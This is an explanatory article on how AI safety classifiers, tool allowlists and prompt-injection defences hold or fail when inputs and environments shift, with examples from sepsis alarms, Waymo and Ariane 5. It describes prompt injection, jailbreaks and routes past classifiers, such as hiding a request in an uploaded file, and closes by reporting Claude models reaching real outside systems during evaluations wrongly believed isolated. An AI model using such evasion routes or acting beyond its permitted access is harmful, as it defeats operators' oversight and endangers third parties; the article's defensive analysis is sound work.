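# When a safety measure keeps working after its inputs or environment change

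## Safety measures and the ways their inputs and surroundings change

A safeguard, or safety measure, is any measure meant to prevent or catch a harmful event. Some safeguards for AI systems are rule-based, meaning they apply a written rule. One of the simplest is an allowlist, in which an engineer lists the tools an AI assistant may use and the software blocks calls to any other tool.

Developers build a learned safeguard by collecting examples, labelling them harmful or harmless, and fitting a model to them, hoping it will also sort unlabelled cases. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes one that guards the company's Claude models. A probe screens all traffic and uses very little compute. It is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers that model computes on the way to its answer. When an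 exchange looks suspicious, the probe passes it to a more powerful classifier.

Hospitals have both sorts too. Many run alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The older alarms follow simple clinical rules, and learned ones such as the Epic Sepsis Model have begun to replace them (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Medical researchers have studied for years how changes in patients or equipment affect such models, so some of the most useful evidence comes from medicine.

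### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A false alarm rate of 1% therefore means that the safeguard flags 1% of harmless cases, not that 1% of its alarms are false.

Many learned safeguards score each case and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises more false alarms, so a miss rate is incomplete without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind Anthropic's system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, meaning real use. That figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so it isn't strictly a false alarm rate. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, though, the false alarm rate can't be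 much higher.

The test distribution is the mix of cases used to evaluate a safeguard, and the deployment distribution is the mix it meets in use. Developers typically choose a threshold that keeps false alarms within a set limit on a sample of harmless requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its refusals), warns that meeting the limit on that sample doesn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere. Curated collections of instructions can differ a lot from what real users type into a chatbot, so the same threshold may give a very different false alarm rate in use.

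A model can become less accurate over time even if nobody changes it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes this effect in a sepsis model built on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010. Suppose the model raises an alarm at a 10% risk and is applied to 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. Compared with its performance in the earlier period, it would miss one more of the 11 patients who have sepsis and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

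### An invented assistant

The calculations from here on use an invented example, in which a company runs a chat assistant with three safeguards. A learned misuse classifier scores every request and flags those above its threshold. A rule-based allowlist limits the tools the assistant can call. Flagged requests go to a review queue, where people decide what to do with them.

Before launch the company tested the classifier on 2,000 harmful requests, most of them short:

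| Harmful requests in the test | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| Long | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

On harmless requests the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

The headline miss rate of 2% is an average over nine parts short requests to one part long, proportions the company set when it assembled the test. No group of requests in the table has that miss rate. The estimate is also subject to chance. With 40 misses in 2,000, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 2.7%, and for the long requests alone it runs from about 7% to 16%. More test cases would narrow those intervals but would not account for a change in what users send.

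### Changes in the inputs and in the right answers

Statisticians sort such changes by asking which part of the probability distribution moved. Write X for the input (a request, along with whatever else the classifier sees) and Y for the right answer, harmful or harmless. P(X) is then the mix of inputs and P(Y) the share of cases that are harmful. P(Y | X) is the chance that a given input is harmful. It also helps to have P(X | Y), which describes what the harmful requests look like among themselves, and likewise the harmless ones. The pieces fit together in two equivalent ways:

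P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

For years, different authors used the same name for different kinds of dataset shift. The table below follows the definitions proposed in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), except that it uses "label shift" in place of "prior probability shift".

| | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
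|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | moves | may move | fixed | usually moves |
| Label shift | usually moves | moves | usually moves | fixed |
| Concept shift | fixed | may move | moves | moves |

The definitions settle only some of these cells. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the literature often doesn't address the rest. The entries with "may" and "usually" follow from the equation.

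**Covariate shift** means that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. If the assistant's users start pasting in whole documents, long requests become more common, but a request that was harmful last month is still harmful. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

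The same textbook's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that some of its authors advised. The company was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. Those differences would not have helped with real patients, and the authors doubted that any conventional correction could fix the data.

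**Label shift** means that the share of harmful cases changes, while harmful and harmless cases each look as they did before. If one in 1,000 requests to the invented assistant is harmful, then out of a million requests the classifier catches 980 harmful ones, misses 20, and flags 4,995 harmless ones, so about 16% of its flags are correct. If the harmful share rises to one in 100, the classifier catches 9,800 harmful requests, misses 200, and flags 4,950 harmless ones, so 66% of its flags are correct.

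The miss rate is 2% and the false alarm rate is 0.5% in both cases, because each rate is measured within one class and the requests in each class look the same as before. Yet ten times as many harmful requests get through and the review queue grows from 5,975 items to 14,750, so the safeguard may no longer be good enough even though its error rates are exactly those found in testing.

These two kinds of shift are less distinct than they appear in the table. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate them by causal direction. They use covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and label shift for problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Misuse of a chat assistant can fit either description, because a bad intention produces the request, but a policy that judges only the text makes the text determine the label. According to the textbook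 chapter, the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both hold when the input fully determines the label.

**Concept shift** means that the right answer for the same input changes. In medicine, the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of failing organs, so the same patient could count as septic under one definition but not the other. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its example of a shift in what the data mean. For the assistant, concept shift occurs when the company rewrites its usage policy, and it may even be present at launch. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note that safety classifiers often follow the policy they learned in training when the company deploying them wants a different one. They built a wrapper that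 adapts a classifier to the deployer's policy without retraining it, and in their tests it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed.

It matters a great deal in practice which of these changes has happened. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gates that answer only when a score clears a threshold, and certified them to be right a given share of the time. They state that every guarantee covers only the distribution on which they certified the gate. In one experiment, the gate had to identify what a user wanted, and they raised the share of requests outside its scope to 30%, which is a label shift. The share of its answers that were right fell to 75.3%, below their usual target of 90%. Reweighting the old data by the exact change raised this to 93.5%, though the gate then answered only 45.5% of the traffic. In another test, they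 changed the outcomes but not the inputs, so reweighting by inputs could not help. Recalibrating with fresh labels corrected for a mild version of this change but roughly halved coverage. When the change was twice as severe, the recalibrated gate stopped answering altogether.

### Changes in the surroundings, and people who adapt

All of the above is about requests and their right answers. A safeguard also depends on things that appear in neither.

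**Environment shift** is a change in the guarded model, the tools, the network, the hardware, the users or the human reviewers, rather than in the input. Butler and colleagues open with a hypothetical example in which a sepsis model works at one hospital and fails at another. The investigators notice that the input data differ, which looks like covariate shift, so they reweight the cases to match the second hospital. This barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment that produces different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

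The invented assistant's environment can change even if the requests it receives do not. The company might replace the underlying model, and a probe fitted to the old model's activations would then be reading numbers that may no longer mean the same thing. Changes in the environment can also weaken rule-based safeguards. If the allowlist permits a calendar tool and the tool's maker adds a function that sends email, the assistant can now send email, even though the allowlist still works as written. Someone also has to decide which of these changes should trigger a new test.

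**Adaptive shift** happens when people change their inputs to get past a safeguard. Spam is the standard case. When a filter catches all the spam seen so far, spammers write messages unlike any of it. The textbook chapter also describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants wear Oxfords without becoming any more creditworthy. The lender's own rule has changed both the mix of inputs, P(X), and what the shoes indicate about repayment, P(Y | X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues accept that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift. Someone who works out that the assistant's classifier is weak on long requests will send long requests, regardless of the company's nine-to-one mix.

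### Several kinds at once

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in several parts of the distribution were rarer than changes in a single part, and considered them impossible to solve. More recent medical writers disagree about the rarity. Butler and colleagues hold that these joint shifts are "more common than not" in healthcare, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* offers a similar view of the mechanisms behind shift, which it presents as a conjecture. Neither claim is based on a count of cases, but both are probably right, because a single event seldom changes only one part of the distribution.

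Wong and colleagues followed the Epic Sepsis Model at 24 US hospitals through the first wave of COVID-19. Between three weeks before the first local case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery. But the number of alerts per day rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. The remaining patients were sicker on average, which changed the mix of inputs and perhaps the share with sepsis. Many had a new viral disease, while many hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection. The staff answering the alerts were under strain. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts and the hospital paused them.

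Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the alert counts can't show whether it was wrong more often. The counts would look the same whether the extra alerts were false alarms or correct alarms about very ill people.

No test result carries over to new conditions without some assumption about what stayed the same, however much data the test used. The textbook chapter gives an example in which the inputs stay exactly as they were but every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs. Nobody looking only at the inputs could tell that anything had changed, and a classifier with a perfect test record would be wrong every time. The company with the invented assistant has 40 misses in 2,000, or 2%, and what it can conclude from that figure about next month's requests depends on what it can assume will stay the same.

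## Writing down what a safeguard needs in order to work

For others to check a claim about a safeguard, the company needs to state which harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, how often it fails, the inputs and environment for which that failure rate holds, and how confident the company is in the rate. Saying only that "the classifier works" leaves out every assumption on which the test result depends.

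Engineers in older fields put such claims into a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition for AI misuse. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope in which the case holds. For a single safeguard, the scope amounts to a list of operating conditions, the inputs and surroundings for which the company claims its test result holds.

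### Six conditions

The six conditions below organize some requirements that appear separately in writing on dataset shift, driving automation and safety cases. They don't come from any one standard.

1. The inputs in deployment lie within the support of the test.
2. The right answer for each input is the same as it was in the test.
3. The safeguard reads the same things in the same form.
4. The response that the safeguard triggers still works.
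5. Nobody chooses inputs to get past the safeguard.
6. The failure rate is still acceptable, given how often people use the system and how bad a miss is.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If all 2,000 harmful requests in the company's test were in English, requests in Welsh lie outside the test's support. The classifier may do well on Welsh requests, but the 2% miss rate isn't evidence that it does. Even within the support, the 2% rate holds only for the test's mix of short and long requests, so the company would do better to claim one rate for short requests and another for long ones.

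The correct label for a request can depend on the customer. Suppose the company sells the assistant to a security firm whose staff write attack code for a living, and allows them to ask for it. The same request now has one correct label for the firm and another for everyone else, but the classifier reads only the text, so it can't tell which applies. Telling the classifier who the customer is would help, but the company would need new test cases because the test contained no requests with that information.

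A classifier can also miss a request because the harmful part never reaches it. Suppose the company adds file uploads, but its software still passes only the typed message to the classifier. If a user types "follow the instructions in the attached file" and the file contains a harmful request, the classifier gives a low score because the typed sentence looks harmless.

A flag prevents harm only if something else acts on it. Blocking software may let a request through when the classifier is slow to reply, and a supposedly isolated machine may have a route to the internet. People who handle flags need enough time to do so.

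Condition 5 is false for almost any misuse safeguard that the public can reach. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by measuring effort instead of a miss rate. Its hypothetical developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and plots how many harmful requests each member gets the assistant to fulfil against the hours spent. The curves represent novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The curves can go out of date quickly, because a much larger pool of people looks for weaknesses after launch. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

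The last condition concerns consequences. Safety engineers rate a protective function by its probability of failure on demand, as Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains, and a miss rate is much the same thing. The number of failures also depends on the number of demands. Clymer and colleagues write the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

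where a is the expected number of misuse attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. In this model safeguards act only on p(t), by making people spend longer. If an attempt takes 100 hours with an unguarded assistant and getting past the safeguards adds 60, the same chance of success now costs 160 hours, which fewer people will spend. The safeguards don't affect a or D. Twice as many attempts means twice the risk.

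### The San Francisco power cut

Condition 4 failed in public during a large power cut in San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) dates the power cut to December 20, 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), nearly a third of the city lost power and traffic lights went dark across major roads.

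Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests a confirmation check before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo set up these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and reports that they worked in smaller outages. It is now adjusting them to the present scale of its service and giving the cars more information about regional power cuts. Its account shows that a check that worked in small outages could add to the trouble in a large one, but not how far demand exceeded capacity, because Waymo gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays.

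A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Somebody may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which could be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Independence matters for the invented review queue too. With a million requests a month, one in 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier produces about 200 flags a day. Suppose the reviewers can handle 300 a day. If flags arrived independently, the daily count would rarely differ from its average by more than about 30, and the reviewers could easily keep up. But flags can have a common cause, such as a news story that prompts thousands of people to ask for the same forbidden thing. If the harmful share rises to one in 100, the classifier produces about 490 flags a day and the backlog grows by 190 a day. After ten days, 1,900 requests are waiting, more than six days'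 work for the reviewers.

### How makers of driverless cars state their conditions

In driving automation, the standard term for a list of operating conditions is the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE J3016, a standard from an engineers' association, defines it as the "operating conditions under which" a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition and notes that the conditions can include restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day. An ODD might be limited to motorways with slow traffic, good lane markings and fair weather.

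Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that without a driver, the system has to enforce its own limits.

A hazard excluded from the ODD can still occur. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products from UL (2023), requires a developer who excludes something to argue that the exclusion doesn't create unacceptable risk. In its example, a car whose ODD excludes snow may still encounter unforecast snow. The developer argues that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the occasional stopped car to be acceptable.

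UL 4600 includes failed traffic signals in one of its examples of situations that developers must consider, but it doesn't cover whether people can safely supervise or drive a vehicle remotely. The consultancy Exponent (2026) recommends a separate document, a "concept of operations", to cover topics such as the role of remote assistants and how a service will grow. An ODD that covers roads and weather can be complete without mentioning how many cars may need help from a remote assistant in the same minute.

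### Recording the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues write down such requirements in an example safety case. Its top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise a given class of risk above a threshold. Narrower claims, each with its evidence, support it. One is that the test requests represent what users pursuing that harm would ask for. Another is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. Under that claim, the developer records that engineers patch weaknesses after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours in the test, but only every 24 hours in deployment. The developer accepts this difference because experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three fulfilled requests a day.

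The paper also numbers the assumptions behind its risk formula and acknowledges that some are false. One is that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year. According to the paper, a developer can make all the assumptions conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

The developer also specifies a response time, promising to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example figures, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. The paper offers no solution for harms that unfold within days.

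Much of the evidence in this safety case is expert judgement, and some of it goes out of date. The safety case dismisses the worry that a model might behave well only during tests, partly because language models did not seem able to do so reliably. That was a judgement about the models of 2025, so a developer reusing the argument has to make the judgement again. None of the claims covers condition 2, a change in what counts as harmful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says to expect some doubt to remain in any typical safety case, even when most of its support is good. Writing an assumption down gives other people something definite to dispute. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, recommends stating the assumptions and the people the safeguards must stop, then reassessing regularly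 because new jailbreaks appear.

### Why language is harder to bound

A car's ODD rests on features such as road type and weather, which people can name and sensors can often measure. Text has few such features. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) calls specifying permitted inputs "often not trivial". It cites an experiment in which a language model reads a description of a series of coin flips and works out which side is up. Descriptions with too many flips count as outside the domain. This boundary is clear because the researchers could count the flips. Nobody has a similar way to measure how far one harmful request is from another when users can rephrase it, translate it or hide it in a story.

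Khlaaf still proposes ODDs for AI systems, defined by categories such as application, users and points of attack, with a separate risk assessment for each application. She argues that evaluating general models is intractable without such limits, and compares the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This is sound advice about what a company should permit, but it doesn't limit what people type, so an assistant meant for questions about broadband will still receive requests for malware.

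Descriptions of an operating domain rest on human understanding of how conditions vary (Ryan and McDermid, 2024, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*), but a learned classifier may react to differences in wording that no person would think to list. Enforcing a boundary based on what requests mean would take a second classifier, with its own miss rate and its own six conditions. Snow also falls regardless of how well a car handles it, whereas people who want to misuse an assistant look for the requests that its classifier handles worst.

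Software can easily enforce some limits on text, such as a maximum word count or a ban on attachments, but the company must still justify what it excludes. If it sent every request over 3,000 words to its reviewers, and 1% of requests were that long, it would add about 330 items a day to a queue that can take 300. Refusing those requests would avoid overloading the reviewers, but some people with harmless long documents would go without help.

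### The claim for the invented assistant

In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives each machine-learning subsystem its own ODD within that of the whole system. The company can do likewise and begin with the classifier:

> The classifier misses at most 1.6% of short English requests that our launch usage policy forbids, and at most 16% of long ones. We have 95% confidence in these two limits, allowing only for sampling error. In our test, the classifier flagged 0.5% of harmless requests.

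The limits are the upper ends of 95% intervals for 18 misses in 1,800 and 22 in 200. The method sets each limit too low about 2.5% of the time, so both hold about 95% of the time. The claim depends on these conditions:

| Condition | What the company writes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | English text, at most 3,000 words, no attachments | Software enforces length and attachments; a language detector, which makes mistakes, screens for English |
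| 2. Right answers | The launch policy applies to every customer | The company controls the policy |
| 3. What the classifier reads | The whole request, in the format of the test | Engineers compared the two formats at launch |
| 4. Response | The assistant withholds its answer until a reviewer decides; at most 300 flags a day; permitted tools keep their launch functions | Staffing for 300 flags; for the tools, only their makers' documentation |
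| 5. Evasion | Users don't search for ways past the classifier | Nothing |
| 6. Acceptable failures | At most 30 misses a month, from a million requests, one in 1,000 harmful, nine short to one long | The test implies 20 misses, or 27 at the top of its interval; the harmful share is a guess |

The company knows that the fifth entry is false for some users. It could replace the entry with a claim about effort, such as how many hours a skilled person needs to get a forbidden answer, but it would first have to pay skilled people to try. Until then, its figures apply only to users who don't try to disguise their requests for forbidden things.

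## Rules and containment that cover every input in a known environment

The company can make a stronger claim about its tool allowlist than about its classifier, because the software that enforces the list does the same thing however anyone words a request. Claims of this kind have the form:

> If the environment satisfies A, then property G holds for every input.

For the allowlist, A might be "every tool call passes through the checking software" and G might be "the assistant never runs a tool that isn't on the list".

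A change in the mix of inputs can't break such a guarantee. Let fail(x) be 1 if input x leads to a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use, summing over all inputs, is

failure rate = Σ P(x) · fail(x)

For the classifier, fail(x) is 1 for some harmful requests, so the rate rises when those requests become more common. For the allowlist, fail(x) is 0 for every x as long as A holds. The sum is then zero whatever P is, even if an attacker picks it. G can fail only when A is false, which gives

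Pr(G fails) ≤ Pr(A is false)

Testing more requests does nothing to shrink the right-hand side. The company has to examine the environment instead.

### What the company can prove about its allowlist

Suppose the list permits a calendar, a calculator and a search of the company's help pages. The model writes text, a parser extracts any tool call from it, and a gate compares the tool's name with the list. If the text contains no call, nothing runs. If the name is on the list, the gate runs that tool, which G allows. If the name isn't on the list, the gate returns an error. The proof consists of these three cases and doesn't depend on any facts about the model or the user.

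The proof does depend on facts about the software around the gate. The gate must be the only way to reach a tool, so the proof would not cover a plug-in that contacts a service directly. The gate and the program that runs the tools must also read the same name from the same text. If a badly formed call contains two names and each program picks a different one, the gate approves one tool and another runs. The list must also be protected from unauthorized edits.

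Even then, G is only about names. The company wants to be sure that the assistant can't send customers' data to outsiders, so it must also assume that no permitted tool can send data out. A calendar that emails invitations to outside addresses would make that assumption false from launch day, even if its maker never updated it. The account a tool runs under also matters, because a calendar that can open one user's diary is less dangerous than one that can open everybody's.

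*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) spells out such assumptions for agents, which are language models that act through tools. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in an email or web page so that a model follows them as if they came from its user. The paper compares a real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and gate but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

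Dongol then gives a computer-checked proof that one simple rule achieves this. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the gate permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof covers every plan and any wording of the injection, provided that each injection triggers a single call and that the point at which the model follows the injection doesn't depend on secrets or the gate's replies.

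The theorem also rests on seven assumptions about the deployment. One is that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the gate. Another is that a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content, which is false if the agent carries memories from one session to the next. A third is that attackers can't write to the sources the agent trusts, which doesn't hold if the agent trusts a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

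Dongol adds that a gate denying every call is trivially secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### Rules that test for a correlate

A rule can be guaranteed to hold for every input and still be useless. For example, a company might try to stop harmful requests with a filter that blocks any request containing one of 300 forbidden words. No request containing those words will get through, but harmful requests only tend to contain them, and the filter won't block the ones that don't.

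Suppose three quarters of the harmful requests in the company's test use technical terms, and the filter misses 10% of those. The rest use everyday words, and the filter misses 70% of those. The overall miss rate is 25%. If the proportions reverse, the miss rate rises to 55% with the same filter. This is covariate shift, and it affects a written rule in the same way as a learned safeguard.

By contrast, on a machine with no network route to the outside, no text that a model writes can send data out over the network, because the rule blocks the transfer itself. A good way to tell the two sorts of rule apart is to ask whether the harm can happen while everything obeys the rule. A harmful request can get past the word filter by avoiding the listed words, but harm that has to travel over the network can't happen without a route. Whether the allowlist prevents harm depends on what the permitted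 tools do.

### An agent design with a stated guarantee

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction among defences against prompt injection. They class as heuristic both detectors and training a model to ignore injected instructions. Their design at Microsoft, FIDES, attaches labels to data and enforces rules about the labels.

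Each piece of data has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the model writes inherits the strictest combination of the labels on what it read. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks the labels. It can block a consequential action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and stop data from going to anyone not allowed to read it.

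Applied naively, this blocks a lot of useful work. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. Once the agent has read the emails, its decision to send anything depends on untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails where the planning model can't see them. A separate model with no tools writes the summary, and the planning model sends it without reading it. A malicious email could still cause the summary to be empty, but it couldn't change the recipient.

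The guarantee covers direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer a little about the secrets that influenced its decisions, and the guarantee doesn't cover timing. It also assumes that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the labels can be trusted.

The authors tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent obeyed injected instructions in 152 cases. With the rules enforced there were none, after the authors reviewed three cases that the benchmark had scored as successes and rejected them. The rules also brought the ordinary agent down to zero, so FIDES's contribution is to recover some of the work that the rules block. With GPT-4o, and no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of tasks:

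| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Plain average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The guarantee therefore lowered performance by about 34 percentage points, partly because the model handled hidden data poorly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES led the ordinary agent under the same rules by 16 points instead of eight. Both models are old now, and a current one would probably lose less. Some of the loss is deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

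The zero also needs careful interpretation, because Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their result confirms that enforcement works when the labels are right. It doesn't show whether a company would label its own data correctly, and a mislabelled field would make A false.

Later designs try to reduce the drawbacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets a person approve tool calls. In its tests on AgentDojo, agents that tracked labels needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than an ordinary agent that completed as many tasks. Each approval still depends on a person reading carefully, though, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm actions all day can tire.

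*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In CaMeL, a 2025 design, a planning model writes the complete plan before the agent sees any untrusted data. For computer use, the planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen and write a branch for each possibility. This guarantees that only actions in the plan can run, in an order the plan allows, but it doesn't protect the data that steer the plan, such as where on the screen to click. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

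By contrast, *Twin Agent* (2026) keeps more of an ordinary agent's flexibility by having one model read untrusted content and pass short hints to a second model that acts. Attacks rarely succeeded in tests, but the paper acknowledges that it offers no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might work. Its results, like the company's 2%, are evidence only about the inputs tested.

### Certified regions for guard classifiers

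A guarantee would be very useful for a learned safeguard too. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempt one for guard classifiers like the company's in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026). Proving properties of a whole language model is currently too hard, so they analyze only its last step. By then the model has turned the text into a list of numbers x, its final activations. The last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which the classifier compares with its threshold.

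The authors collect the activations of known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. Since the squeezing function always rises, the lowest score in the box belongs to the lowest total, which is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If that one corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

A toy classifier with two activations flags text when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. If x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the lowest total in that box is 1, at the corner (1, 1), so the box passes. The classifier also correctly flags a harmful prompt at (0.4, 0), where the total is 0.8, but including that prompt means extending the box to x₁ = 0.4. The lowest total is then −0.2, at the corner (0.4, 1), so the box fails even if no prompt ever produces those activations.

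None of the boxes passed for any of the three classifiers, which were of different sizes and trained to recognise toxic text. Empty corners were one reason. Another was that some of the known harmful prompts inside the boxes scored 0.07 or less, and a box that contains a missed prompt can't pass. The largest classifier, built on Llama-3.1-8B, caught all 100 harmful examples in its ordinary test but missed some of the 10,000 used to build the regions.

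A probabilistic version replaces the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same activations, and calculates the share of each distribution that lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, the smallest. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100%, but the ordinary test results imply that its false alarm rate then rose from 6% to 59%. The shares hold only for the mix of harmful prompts used to fit the distributions.

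If a box did pass, the company would know that the classifier flags any text whose activations fall inside it, but not which texts those are. For GPT-2, the single box contained 83% of new harmful prompts, but only 56% of the test prompts inside it were harmful. For Llama, it contained only 23% of the harmful ones. The certificate doesn't cover kinds of harm that nobody included when drawing the box, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn a point in the box back into text to see what it means. Rewording a request might also move it outside the box, because the proof doesn't cover the part of the model that converts words into activations. The guarantee is sound, but its A, "this request lands in the box", is an assumption about inputs that covariate shift can break.

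### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. It converted several numbers from one format to another, and a number too large for the new format would stop the computer. Engineers had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was related to horizontal velocity. It couldn't reach the limit on Ariane 4's flight path during the roughly 40 seconds after lift-off when this code ran, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal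 velocity five times as fast.

In the terms used above, A was "this variable stays below its limit", which was true on Ariane 4 because of its trajectory. The code had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

The backup unit had identical hardware and software. It stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. A second copy protects against a random fault in one unit, but not against a false assumption built into both.

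The inquiry board found no justification in the source code for leaving the variables unprotected, and thought the volume of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. They replaced the unit with a software stand-in in the full flight simulations. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals was feasible and would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

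### Evaluations wrongly believed to be isolated

Companies that test whether AI models can break into computers usually do it on isolated machines, with fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation firm, Irregular. Both companies believed the machines were isolated. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

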